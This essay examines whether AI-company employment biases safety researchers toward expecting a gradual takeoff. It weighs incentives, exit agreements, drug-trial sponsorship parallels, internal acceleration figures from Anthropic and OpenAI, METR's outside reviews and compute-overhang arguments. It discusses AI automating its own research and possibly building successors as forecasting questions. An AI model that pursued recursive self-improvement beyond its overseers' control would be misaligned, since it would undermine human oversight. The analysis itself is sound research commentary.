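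Carlsmith also did not share OpenAI's kind of gradualism when he joined Anthropic. Short of luck, his best hope for controlling superintelligence is that weaker AIs quickly make a huge amount of scientific progress in a field where nobody can learn by trial and error from the failures that matter most. Soares made a similar argument against learning from a series of releases. Carlsmith wrote that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, and that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan. Anthropic hired him anyway, so belief in a manageable, step-by-step transition can't be a strict condition of employment there.

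Outside critics are more pessimistic about what happens to researchers after they are hired. Remmelt Ellen, who wants people worried about AI to stay out of the companies altogether, argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) that people lose perspective when they work long hours for a profit-making company among others on similar pay. His evidence for this is thin. He mentions a safety researcher who offered to read his outline of the problem of controlling AI but never did, and busy people in any field often do the same.

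One of Ellen's readers expected worried employees to change the company's beliefs instead. The reader argued that members of an organisation tend to converge in their beliefs, so a persuasive worrier makes the whole company a little more worried, and if such people stay away, their jobs will go to people who don't care. This argument has some merit, particularly for a small company, but in a company of several thousand, a new recruit hears far more opinions than the recruit can change. Departures make the imbalance worse, because the remaining staff have fewer worried colleagues to talk to. According to Nolan, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half of the company's staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left.

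### The pull of useful work

Commercial pressure also affects what safety researchers work on. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told the news site Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side and that there had been room for research with no obvious commercial use. He thought it would be harder to stay insulated now (*The perils of AI safety’s insularity*). OpenAI had promised its superintelligence safety team a fifth of its computing power, but half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that the team never received it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote on leaving in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

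Strauss and colleagues concluded that business incentives increasingly shape what AI companies study. Most of the companies' governance papers focused on how well models perform, with little attention to how people use them, and research on ethics and bias now came only from universities. But only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes uses such as persuasion and misinformation, so employment at a company can't be the main reason these topics are neglected.

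The most direct testimony is from Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026 that working at AI companies badly distorts how safety researchers think and that people should weigh this before taking such a job. When readers asked for details, he listed examples. He did not mention takeoff in any of them, but several would affect a person's views on it if he is right.

| Distortion on Gao's list | Probable effect on views about takeoff |
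|---|---|
| Rewards for work that makes models stronger or goes into the product | Toward gradualism, because such work helps safety mainly if its lessons carry over to later models |
| Little reward for asking how a method that works now might fail in the long run | Toward gradualism, because abrupt changes are among the ways it could fail |
| A feeling that the company's speed and success are good in themselves, worst at Anthropic | None that is clear, since a company can try to win a fast or a slow race |
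| Much more trust in what one can see than in abstract argument | Toward gradualism while visible progress is steady, and away from it if progress visibly speeds up |
| A preference for tiny improvements to big projects over ambitious research | Weakly toward gradualism, because small improvements need time to add up |
| Too high an opinion of knowledge inside the companies | None by itself, but it makes outsiders' arguments easier to ignore |

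Trust in visible results is probably the most important entry on the list for beliefs about takeoff. The classic argument for a sudden takeoff is an abstract one about what happens when AI begins to improve itself, and for a long time there were no results to observe. Someone who works with experiments every day could come to dismiss that argument as idle talk even without a financial incentive. Gao thinks the habit is partly healthy and that LessWrong could use slightly more of it.

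To check his claim, he pointed out that typical company staff often underestimate both how fast AI will improve and how alarmingly it will misbehave, though one reader replied that most other people also underestimate the speed. Another reader suggested that staff call a released model well aligned because they compare it with unreleased ones that behave worse. If so, their view is distorted by access to models that outsiders haven't seen.

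Gao also thought that LessWrong has its own distortions, roughly opposite to those at the companies, and that the best remedy is to spend time in both places and correct for both. Some readers objected that people can always appear balanced by choosing which two groups to place themselves between, and that the truth need not lie in the middle. Gao agreed that LessWrong was much closer to sanity, and said he had brought up its faults because some of its habits annoyed him. He is more credible because he was criticising his own workplace, but most LessWrong readers already believed his criticism.

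Gao, Leike and Carlsmith were mainly describing how hard AI is to make safe and how much the companies care. Habryka's complaint about incentives was also about the difficulty of alignment. A researcher can be far too optimistic about alignment and still expect a takeoff of six months. But alignment looks easier with more time to work on it, so a bias in one belief probably affects the other. Even so, nobody in these discussions reports having moved toward gradualism after joining a company, or having seen a colleague do so.

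### What staff could not say

A company can also make its staff look more gradualist than they are by silencing those who disagree with gradualism. In May 2024 Vox reporter Kelsey Piper described OpenAI's exit agreement for departing employees, in a passage reprinted by Futurism. The agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all the shares they had already earned, which were probably worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo, who quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly around the time of AGI, confirmed that he had given up shares.

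Altman apologised. In a reply quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that he hadn't known about it. Documents leaked to Vox a few days later cast doubt on that last claim. Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*.

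Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Quartz noted that people were not released if the promise not to disparage was mutual. One of Anthropic's critics reported that some of its severance agreements had contained similar hidden clauses, and that Anthropic backed off only after the outcry over OpenAI.

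These terms covered criticism of the company, so a former employee could safely have written that takeoff would probably take three months. Adding that OpenAI's habit of releasing models was therefore reckless would have been risky. The agreements may have hidden what people thought should follow from a fast takeoff more than they hid whether people expected one.

If the agreements had kept a large number of believers in fast takeoff quiet, those people should have spoken up once the agreements ended. In the weeks afterwards, a group of current and former employees did come forward, saying that OpenAI put profit and growth first and had used hardball tactics, including the exit agreements, to stop workers from voicing concerns. Kokotajlo accused the company of "recklessly racing" to be first, as quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. These serious accusations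 are about OpenAI's conduct and give little information about how long a takeoff would last. People who expected a sudden takeoff would have had good reason to make them, and so would gradualists who thought the company was behaving badly.

Current employees face different pressures, only some of which are written rules. Carlsmith negotiated the rules that apply to him before he joined Anthropic. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also planned to keep the communications staff informed of what he was writing about AI, and he expected informal pressure and lack of time to have some effect.

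Carlsmith used this freedom immediately. In the post announcing his new job, he wrote that the technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future and that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. Anthropic's communications staff saw the post before he published it. Some staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. So at least some employees of these companies can express alarm publicly. But Carlsmith was an established writer whom Anthropic wanted to hire, and a junior researcher without a reputation may feel much less free to speak under the same rules.

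### What drug trials suggest

No one has measured how much an AI company's money changes its researchers' opinions. Medicine has the best data on a similar question, because drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of independent studies reach a favourable conclusion, the second figure means about two-thirds of sponsored ones will.

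The sponsored studies were no worse by the usual measures of quality, and more of them had adequate blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. The review rated the evidence on conclusions as low in quality.

Figures like these may partly reflect companies paying for trials of better drugs or testing them against weaker rivals. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of psychiatric drugs but had different funders. When the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine sponsored a trial against a placebo, 47% of patients improved on the drug and 31% on the placebo, a gap of 16 points. In trials that the maker did not sponsor, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The difference between the two gaps,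 14 points, is the sponsorship effect for paroxetine. Across 509 published trials, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved.

Most of the sponsorship effect Oostrom found seems to come from which trials get published. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well, and this pattern was much weaker for trials the drug's maker didn't fund. She found results for only 23% of a set of registered trials, which suggests that about four trials were run for each one she could see. When she assumed the same ratio throughout her data and filled in the missing trials with disappointing ones like those she had, the sponsorship effect shrank by about 90%. Under a more cautious assumption, it shrank by about half. Trial length, dosage and the other design choices she could measure explained about 4% of the effect, with a wide margin of error.

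So the drug companies seem to have had their influence mainly by choosing which results to publish. Each trial may have been honest even though the published record as a whole was misleading. The AI equivalent would be a company that publishes the experiments in which lessons carried over from one model to the next and withholds the others. Its researchers could all be sincere, and outsiders who read their papers would become gradualists too. Strauss and colleagues report that companies are keeping more of their findings internal, so such selection is possible, but nobody has shown that it favours evidence of continuity.

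Some studies of drug research come closer to showing motivated reasoning. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* analysed animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs and found larger benefits in the studies without industry funding. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions in favour of the drug, against 21 of 28 of the others, though the sample is small enough for this difference to be chance. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 91.5% of industry-sponsored trials with a company employee among the authors favoured the sponsor, against 78.8% of those without one. These employees are the closest match to safety researchers who work for AI companies, but the gap could also arise if companies assign their own staff to the drugs they expect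 to succeed.

The comparison with drug trials is weak in at least two ways. A drug maker always wants its own drug to win, so the direction of the bias is predictable. An AI company may benefit from one belief about takeoff when it launches a chatbot and from the opposite belief when it is looking for investors. Oostrom could also measure bias in drug trials because unsponsored trials had tested the same pills. Takeoff hasn't happened, so there is no independent result to compare with a company researcher's forecast. Bias in these forecasts therefore can't be measured at present, and it is probably easier to fall into because no result will prove anyone wrong for years.

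Medicine's remedy for sponsorship bias may apply to AI companies better than its measurements of that bias do. In 2005 leading journals began to refuse trials that had not been registered before enrolling patients, and the sponsorship effect fell afterward, although other rules on openness were changing as well. Researchers at AI companies could do something similar by writing down how fast they expect takeoff to be, and what would change their minds, before they take the job or see the next model. One of Anthropic's critics has asked its staff to state in advance what evidence would make them leave. Carlsmith has done part of this, because anyone can compare what he published before he held company shares with what he writes later.

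## The case that company staff had better evidence

A researcher whose views change after joining an AI company may have learned something new. Staff see experimental results months before outsiders hear of them, and they work every day with unreleased models. They can also look up how people use those models, how often the models fail, and how much each training run improved on the last. If this evidence pointed to gradual progress, staff would believe in it earlier than outsiders and with better reason, and their shares and colleagues would have little influence on that belief.

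The argument is most persuasive on whether progress is continuous. The public sees only the models that a company releases, while staff also see the versions in between. Suppose a model's score on some test rises by two points a month and the company releases a new model every six months. Staff see the score rise steadily, while everyone else sees no change for six months and then a 12-point jump. An outsider could reasonably conclude from the releases that AI advances in leaps, but staff would be right to disagree.

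Staff can also use scaling laws to predict roughly how strong a large model will be before the company trains it. Those who have watched many such forecasts come true have a legitimate reason to doubt that AI will suddenly surprise its makers.

### The RLSlow result

The most precisely dated example of inside knowledge comes from OpenAI. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, recalled RLSlow, a research project on reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models by having them attempt many problems and reinforcing the attempts that end in a correct answer. For years this had not worked well, because models made so many mistakes along the way that they seldom reached a correct answer.

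In mid-2023 RLSlow produced the first results that made Pachocki confident OpenAI could scale up this kind of training. He and a colleague stayed at the office that night. He writes that they were trying to take in that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves in their lifetimes, and wondering how to alert people, not thinking about products or test scores.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, according to Papernotes' *OpenAI o1*, a set of notes on AI research. The company showed that performance rose with more computing power in training and with more time to think before answering. So a few people at OpenAI knew of a new way to make models stronger about 14 months before the public did.

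This was a large advantage in forecasting. In mid-2023 GPT-4 did barely better than guessing on GPQA, a test of science questions that people with PhDs in the subject can mostly answer. OpenAI's o1 model got about 70% right. Some of the gain came from its stronger base model, GPT-4o. But an outsider forecasting from public models alone in the summer of 2023 would have lacked one of the main reasons to expect such a score.

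RLSlow shows that staff can know something important early, but not how often their early impressions are right. Pachocki wrote about it three years later, when it was clear that reasoning models had worked. Companies must also have internal results that look promising at first and then come to nothing, and chief scientists have less reason to write essays about those.

It is also hard to connect RLSlow to belief in a gradual takeoff. Pachocki's conclusion that night was about timelines, specifically how capable machines would become within his lifetime. A second way to scale models is, if anything, a reason to expect faster progress. And OpenAI published its preference for a slow takeoff in February 2023, some months before the result, so that preference can't have come from it.

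The 14-month delay also counts against part of OpenAI's case for gradual development. The company had claimed that one benefit of releasing models step by step was to give the public and governments time to adapt. In this case, they learned of a major change in how AI improves only when a product was ready, so a development that looked fairly smooth inside the company surprised people outside it. OpenAI had an understandable motive for silence, since an announcement would have helped its rivals.

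Pachocki still relies on evidence that others can't see. He wrote in September 2026 that, "based on internal results" he didn't describe, he strongly expects the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. If he is right, the inside evidence now favours a faster takeoff. He drew a cautious conclusion from the results, hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

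### What the companies measured in 2026

Until 2026, outsiders could do little more than decide whether to trust remarks like Pachocki's. That year, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much AI was speeding up their own work. These figures are the closest thing to a public sample of the evidence that staff had been using.

Anthropic was the first to publish, in June, with *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and the company's co-founder Jack Clark. Its best-known figure is that the typical engineer merged eight times as much finished code a day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the essay, the baseline is 2021 to 2025. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, compared with a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code, its coding agent, came out in February 2025.

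Favaro and Clark call the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The timing of the increase is more informative than its size. Output per engineer was flat for four years, rose in 2025 when Claude began running code itself, and rose more steeply in 2026 when Claude began working for longer without help. Hiring better engineers would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

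Anthropic had also polled 130 people from its research teams in March. It asked them to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, with what they would have produced without AI on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question and software developers have overestimated such gains before.

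The essay's most interesting experiment tested judgement, which is the part of research that people still mostly do. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher, working with Claude on an open-ended problem such as a training run that kept crashing, had taken a wrong turn. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's suggestion was better.

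Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026, a gain of about 17 moments out of 129. The improvement is real if the judge is reliable, but the sample is small, and the test favours the models because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person was wrong. According to a footnote, when the same test was run on 127 moments when the person's next step had been good, the judge preferred the models only about 20% of the time.

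Combining the two results gives a more modest estimate. If researchers take a wrong turn at one decision in five, and the models do as well as these percentages suggest, a model would beat the person at about 29% of all decisions. If researchers take a wrong turn at one decision in two, the figure would be 42%. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how often its researchers take wrong turns. Favaro and Clark say that this is not a like-for-like comparison of human and machine judgement, and that people are still better at seeing the bigger picture.

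Claude is much stronger when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests every new model by asking it to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that real training runs haven't sped up nearly as much.

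OpenAI then published *Research acceleration* (2026) on 6 September, the same day as Pachocki's essay. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of labour by agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. But an agent may achieve much less or much more in eight hours than a person would, so the ratio is a poor guide to how much research the agents do.

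OpenAI acknowledged weaknesses in its numbers. Researchers were running more experiments, but they also had far more computing power than in 2025. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The success rates excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' work. OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to rise less than these measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

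A second *Research acceleration* report from OpenAI, on 18 November, estimated that the agents were completing, without help, 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours. But OpenAI said that people were still central to AI development.

Agents' success rates on individual tasks vary widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but failed about three-quarters of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The average also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. If they learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, the success rate will rise even if the agents don't improve. If they grow bolder and delegate harder work, the rate will understate the agents' progress.

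### METR's checks on Anthropic

Insiders chose and collected all of these figures. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, has done the most to check such claims from outside, mainly at Anthropic.

In May 2026, METR published its first review, which covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR thought the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small, with questions that were too coarse and framed in a way that could sway the answers. Anthropic's summary also counted one blank answer as a "no".

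METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating all of it. That matters for takeoff speed, because research could already be moving much faster when it is only half automated.

In the end METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it cited different evidence, namely its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's argument rested substantially on material that the public couldn't see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic's staff had more data than anyone, but outside evidence supported their conclusion better than their own report did.

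In July Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code meant for research as a whole. Kwa gave his own view, and some of his colleagues disagreed with it. He began with a standard formula from economics:

U = M^β

U, which Kwa calls researcher uplift, is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output. M is the factor by which the amount of code grows, and β is the share of working time researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes that AI helps only with code.

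This formula also assumes that code is a moderately good substitute for other work, such as thinking and planning. Kwa found that the uplift stays close to 2.8 whether code is a poor substitute or a good one. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved their time to other work as coding got faster. To produce eight times as much code in the little time they still spend on it, they must be coding more than 20 times faster, and all the time they saved goes into other research. If it is a good substitute, researchers will have moved nearly all their time to coding, and need to be only about four times faster.

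| What Kwa assumed | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| Code replaces other work to a moderate degree | 2.83 |
| Code replaces other work poorly | 2.75 |
| Code replaces other work well | 3.07 |
| AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code | 2.33–2.66 |
| The same, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.84–2.08 |

The last row comes from an earlier METR trial, in which developers wrote more lines when allowed to use AI. The trial was small and its models are now out of date, so 1.83 is a rough figure. Kwa also worried about code that people write only because it has become easy, such as a project-diagramming tool that nobody would have built by hand. He settled on an uplift of about 2.5.

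Kwa's estimate depends more on β, the share of their time researchers spent coding. He set it at one half, roughly the middle of what people told him was reasonable. At one third, the formula would give an uplift of exactly 2, and at one quarter, about 1.7. Anthropic could determine the actual share from its own records.

When Kwa posted the note on LessWrong, a reader described a different limit. Their team could test product ideas faster and more cheaply than before, but found good ones about as often. If AI research works the same way, the extra code leads to more failed experiments for each success, and an estimate based on code will be too high.

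Anthropic's own estimate was lower than Kwa's. In April it had said that AI's contribution was well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa thought that the two estimates measured different things, since progress depends on computing power as well as people. He used a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit:

speed-up of AI research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

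With computing power held fixed, an uplift of 2.83 makes research only 1.77 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to raise researchers' output about 3.5 times, and Kwa thought Anthropic might reach that within about a year. He did not find the 1.77 figure reassuring, because computing power was tripling every year, and by the same rule that alone multiplies the speed of research by about 1.6 a year.

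### The November assessment

METR had much better access in the autumn. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and use of AI. They took no payment, but Anthropic let them use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

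METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this on a combined score from many tests, which had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times.

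Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities or that Anthropic tunes its models to such tests less than other developers do.

Inside access helped most in explaining why progress had accelerated. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. An outsider looking only at test scores could have seen that progress had sped up but would have had trouble establishing why.

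Readers can't check most of this. Under the terms of its access, METR let Anthropic remove non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could speed up other AI developers, which is plausible, since a list of methods that accelerate research would be valuable to a rival. Without that evidence, outsiders who accept the doubling are trusting METR's judgement, much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's.

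In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR was able to read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

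The distinction mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public sentence may have been accurate by the company's best estimate, but it left readers more confident than the company was that progress was below the threshold. In this small case, staff had evidence for faster progress while the public got a calmer account.

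### How well staff use what they know

Better evidence should lead to better forecasts, but Leo Gao has said that typical staff underestimate how fast AI will improve. If he is right, they err in the direction we would expect of people who believe in gradual takeoff. Gao gave no figures, though, and staff could still be better forecasters than the public if outsiders underestimate progress even more.

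Company leaders may err in the opposite direction. Around the release of GPT-5.5, The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had called progress surprisingly slow and promised big leaps. Presumably he had expected faster progress, and few people have seen as much of OpenAI's unreleased work. Anthropic also warned in 2023 that its staff might overestimate the pace of progress because they worked on it. None of these remarks is a scored forecast, but they make it hard to argue that inside knowledge pushes everyone towards the same view.

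Company staff also differ widely in what they have access to. On the night of the RLSlow result, a handful of people at OpenAI knew about it and hundreds did not. A junior safety researcher at a company of several thousand may know almost nothing about the company's best unreleased training method. Better evidence could therefore explain the views of research leaders, but very little about the views of other staff.

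Google DeepMind's safety researchers made the written case for continuity in 2025 with evidence that any outsider could have assembled. They may have found it more convincing because of what they had seen at work, but outsiders can examine every step of the argument.

When Gao complained that staff overrate inside knowledge, readers replied by citing Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, the US government's secret history of the Vietnam War. Shortly before Henry Kissinger entered the White House, Ellsberg had warned him about how access to secret intelligence affects a person.

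Ellsberg said that people who gain access to secret material soon forget ever having lacked it and come to regard those without it as fools. After two or three years they discover how much the material leaves out and how often it is wrong. Until then they find it very hard to learn from anyone without a clearance, because they keep asking themselves, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" This is so exhausting that they eventually stop listening. When Ellsberg later urged Kissinger to read the Pentagon Papers, Kissinger doubted that he had anything to learn from them, since the government now made policy very differently.

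One person replied that the warning matched their own experience exactly, and that the vast majority of company employees had been there for less than two or three years. The headcounts fit this, as Anthropic grew so quickly in 2026 that around two-fifths of its employees in November had probably been there for less than six months. If Ellsberg is right about the timing, most of Anthropic's staff are still at the stage when inside information seems most impressive.

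The comparison with the Pentagon is imperfect. Ellsberg's officials could spend a career with secrets that nobody outside would ever see, while an AI company releases many of its models within months, and its staff can then see how their private opinions held up. Safety researchers also publish papers and argue on public forums. But the case for better evidence leaves out Ellsberg's warning that access can make people worse at weighing outsiders' arguments, even as it gives them more information. A safety researcher might, for example, discount the abstract argument for a sudden takeoff because its proponents haven't seen the latest model.

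Ellsberg's problem would also preserve whatever view a person already held, so it can't explain why staff would become gradualists. It could lead a gradualist at OpenAI to ignore MIRI, or Pachocki to ignore an outside economist who thinks his expectations for self-improvement are too high.

### From a speed-up to a takeoff

The 2026 figures all describe how fast AI research is going now, or how much AI contributes to it. Takeoff speed depends on how the speed-up changes over time, which one measurement can't show.

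Suppose METR is right that AI is improving twice as fast as before, and that getting from human-level AI to something far beyond it would take 30 years at the old rate. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the takeoff will last 15 years. If the pace doubles again every year, the takeoff will last only four, because those years will bring 2, 4, 8 and 16 years of progress at the old rate. In the first year, the two paths look the same to everyone, including people with full access.

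Inside evidence can help distinguish gradual from rapid takeoff. The economic model in Google DeepMind's safety plan depends on whether each doubling of AI's software efficiency takes less time than the last. A company could estimate this from its own records if it tracked both research effort and the resulting gains for long enough, and separated out the effect of new chips. Published measures cover parts of this. Code counts, polls and task success concern research effort, and METR's combined score concerns results, but the record of rapid acceleration goes back only about a year.

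Staff also know first-hand what slows research down. Favaro and Clark report that people at Anthropic now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it and have more ideas than the company can pursue. They connect this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole can get. If AI did 95% of research instantly and people still had to do the other 5% at the old speed, research would be only 20 times as fast. A researcher who often waits for reviews and chips has a good reason to doubt that takeoff will last only weeks, apart from their employer's interests.

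But bottlenecks can move or disappear. Anthropic already has Claude check proposed code for bugs, and its test of 129 moments showed improvement in judgement, which had looked like a permanent human job. Favaro and Clark think the trend is unlikely to stall and find it plausible that AI will build its own successors. So researchers with the same daily experience could expect either a gradual or a fast takeoff, depending on whether they think people will remain essential.

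Outsiders had some evidence too. It was publicly known that the length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. That implies progress about 1.75 times as fast as before, which is close to what METR found after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, though the two measures are different and the agreement may be partly luck. In August METR also published a study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, who looked for an acceleration in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms.

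METR's inside access gave it a much better idea of the causes of the acceleration and a somewhat better idea of its size, but did not produce agreement about what comes next. Much of the evidence that Anthropic removed had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about how to combine it.

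## The compute overhang argument and whether OpenAI acted on it

In 2023 OpenAI argued that building AI sooner would probably make takeoff slower, partly by reducing the compute overhang, the unused computing power that developers could suddenly apply to AI. If the overhang is large when human-level AI arrives, its developers can scale up their systems all at once. If they have already used most of it, further growth has to wait until someone makes more chips, which takes years and is hard to hide.

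OpenAI's statement made the overhang argument in half a sentence, and some readers thought it was backwards. In a LessWrong discussion, *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, one pointed out that if AGI came very soon, developers would have spent far less than they could by then, so the overhang should be large. Another thought Altman was comparing early AGI with AGI after a long delay. If everyone stopped work for ten years, chips would improve so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

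Some readers imagined a ten-year timeline in which developers work on AI the whole time and need all ten years, while others imagined one in which developers stop for ten years and then finish quickly. Unused computing power builds up mainly if they stop. The overhang argument is therefore a fairly good objection to pausing and then suddenly resuming, but a much weaker reason to speed up development.

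### A hundredfold jump

Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run costs $100 million and a determined developer could buy $10 billion of computing. That developer could jump to a run a hundred times larger. The two sudden gains in ability that Google DeepMind's safety researchers identified each involved only about ten times more computing power, so a hundredfold jump could easily bring more surprises.

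Suppose also that chip makers increase available computing power by 30% a year whatever AI companies do. If developers triple the size of their largest run every year, they will hit the limit after about five and a half years. From then on, their runs can grow only as fast as the chip supply, and the next tenfold increase will take almost nine years. If human-level AI arrives around that time, its successors will have to come slowly, at least if they need much more computing power.

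If all developers instead stop for five years, the largest run will still cost $100 million, but the available computing will have grown to $37 billion at today's prices. When they resume, the largest run could use 370 times as much computing as before.

| After five years | Largest run | Computing available | Jump still available | Time for supply to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers keep building; supply grows 30% a year | $24 billion | $37 billion | 1.5-fold | 8.8 years |
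| Developers stop; supply grows 30% a year | $0.1 billion | $37 billion | 370-fold | 8.8 years |
| Developers keep building; their success makes supply double every year | $24 billion | $320 billion | 13-fold | 3.3 years |

The last row drops the assumption that AI companies have no effect on the chip supply. Building early then leaves room for a 13-fold jump, and the supply grows much faster during takeoff. That jump is still far smaller than the one left by stopping, but building early no longer leads to nine slow years.

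### Whether a developer could use it all at once

The table also assumes that spending increases AI ability immediately. Zach Stein-Perlman questioned this in *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He set out two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, a company soon catches up to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, it continues from where it stopped at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays progress by a year and creates no overhang. He thought the truth was in between but did not know where.

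One reason to doubt that developers would fully catch up is that they learn from each run how to do the next. A very large run would go better if the company had done one a tenth of the size a year earlier. By this reasoning, a developer in the second row of the table could not use the whole 370-fold increase at once and would waste a good deal of money trying.

The overhang also has to be released suddenly to cause a jump. If a government capped the size of training runs and then raised the cap a little each year, there would be no jump. Stein-Perlman recommended something like this. OpenAI's 2023 statement suggested that the leading developers might at some point limit how fast they increase computing power. Such a limit would cause a jump if it ended abruptly, so OpenAI's safety proposal depends on ending it gradually.

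### Whether chips improve regardless of AI

A pause creates a large overhang only if chips keep improving during it. A commenter on *Against Argument from Overhang Risk* imagined a three-year pause in which Nvidia released three new generations of its top consumer chip. The latest generation had been four times better than its predecessor at running AI models. If each new generation improved as much, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing by the end of the pause.

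That was probably too generous, because the two chips behind the fourfold figure came out about two years apart. At that pace, a three-year pause would bring an eightfold gain. Chip makers would also have less reason to design chips for AI if nobody could train larger models. But an eightfold gain is still large, and demand from phones, games and ordinary data centres would sustain some of the progress.

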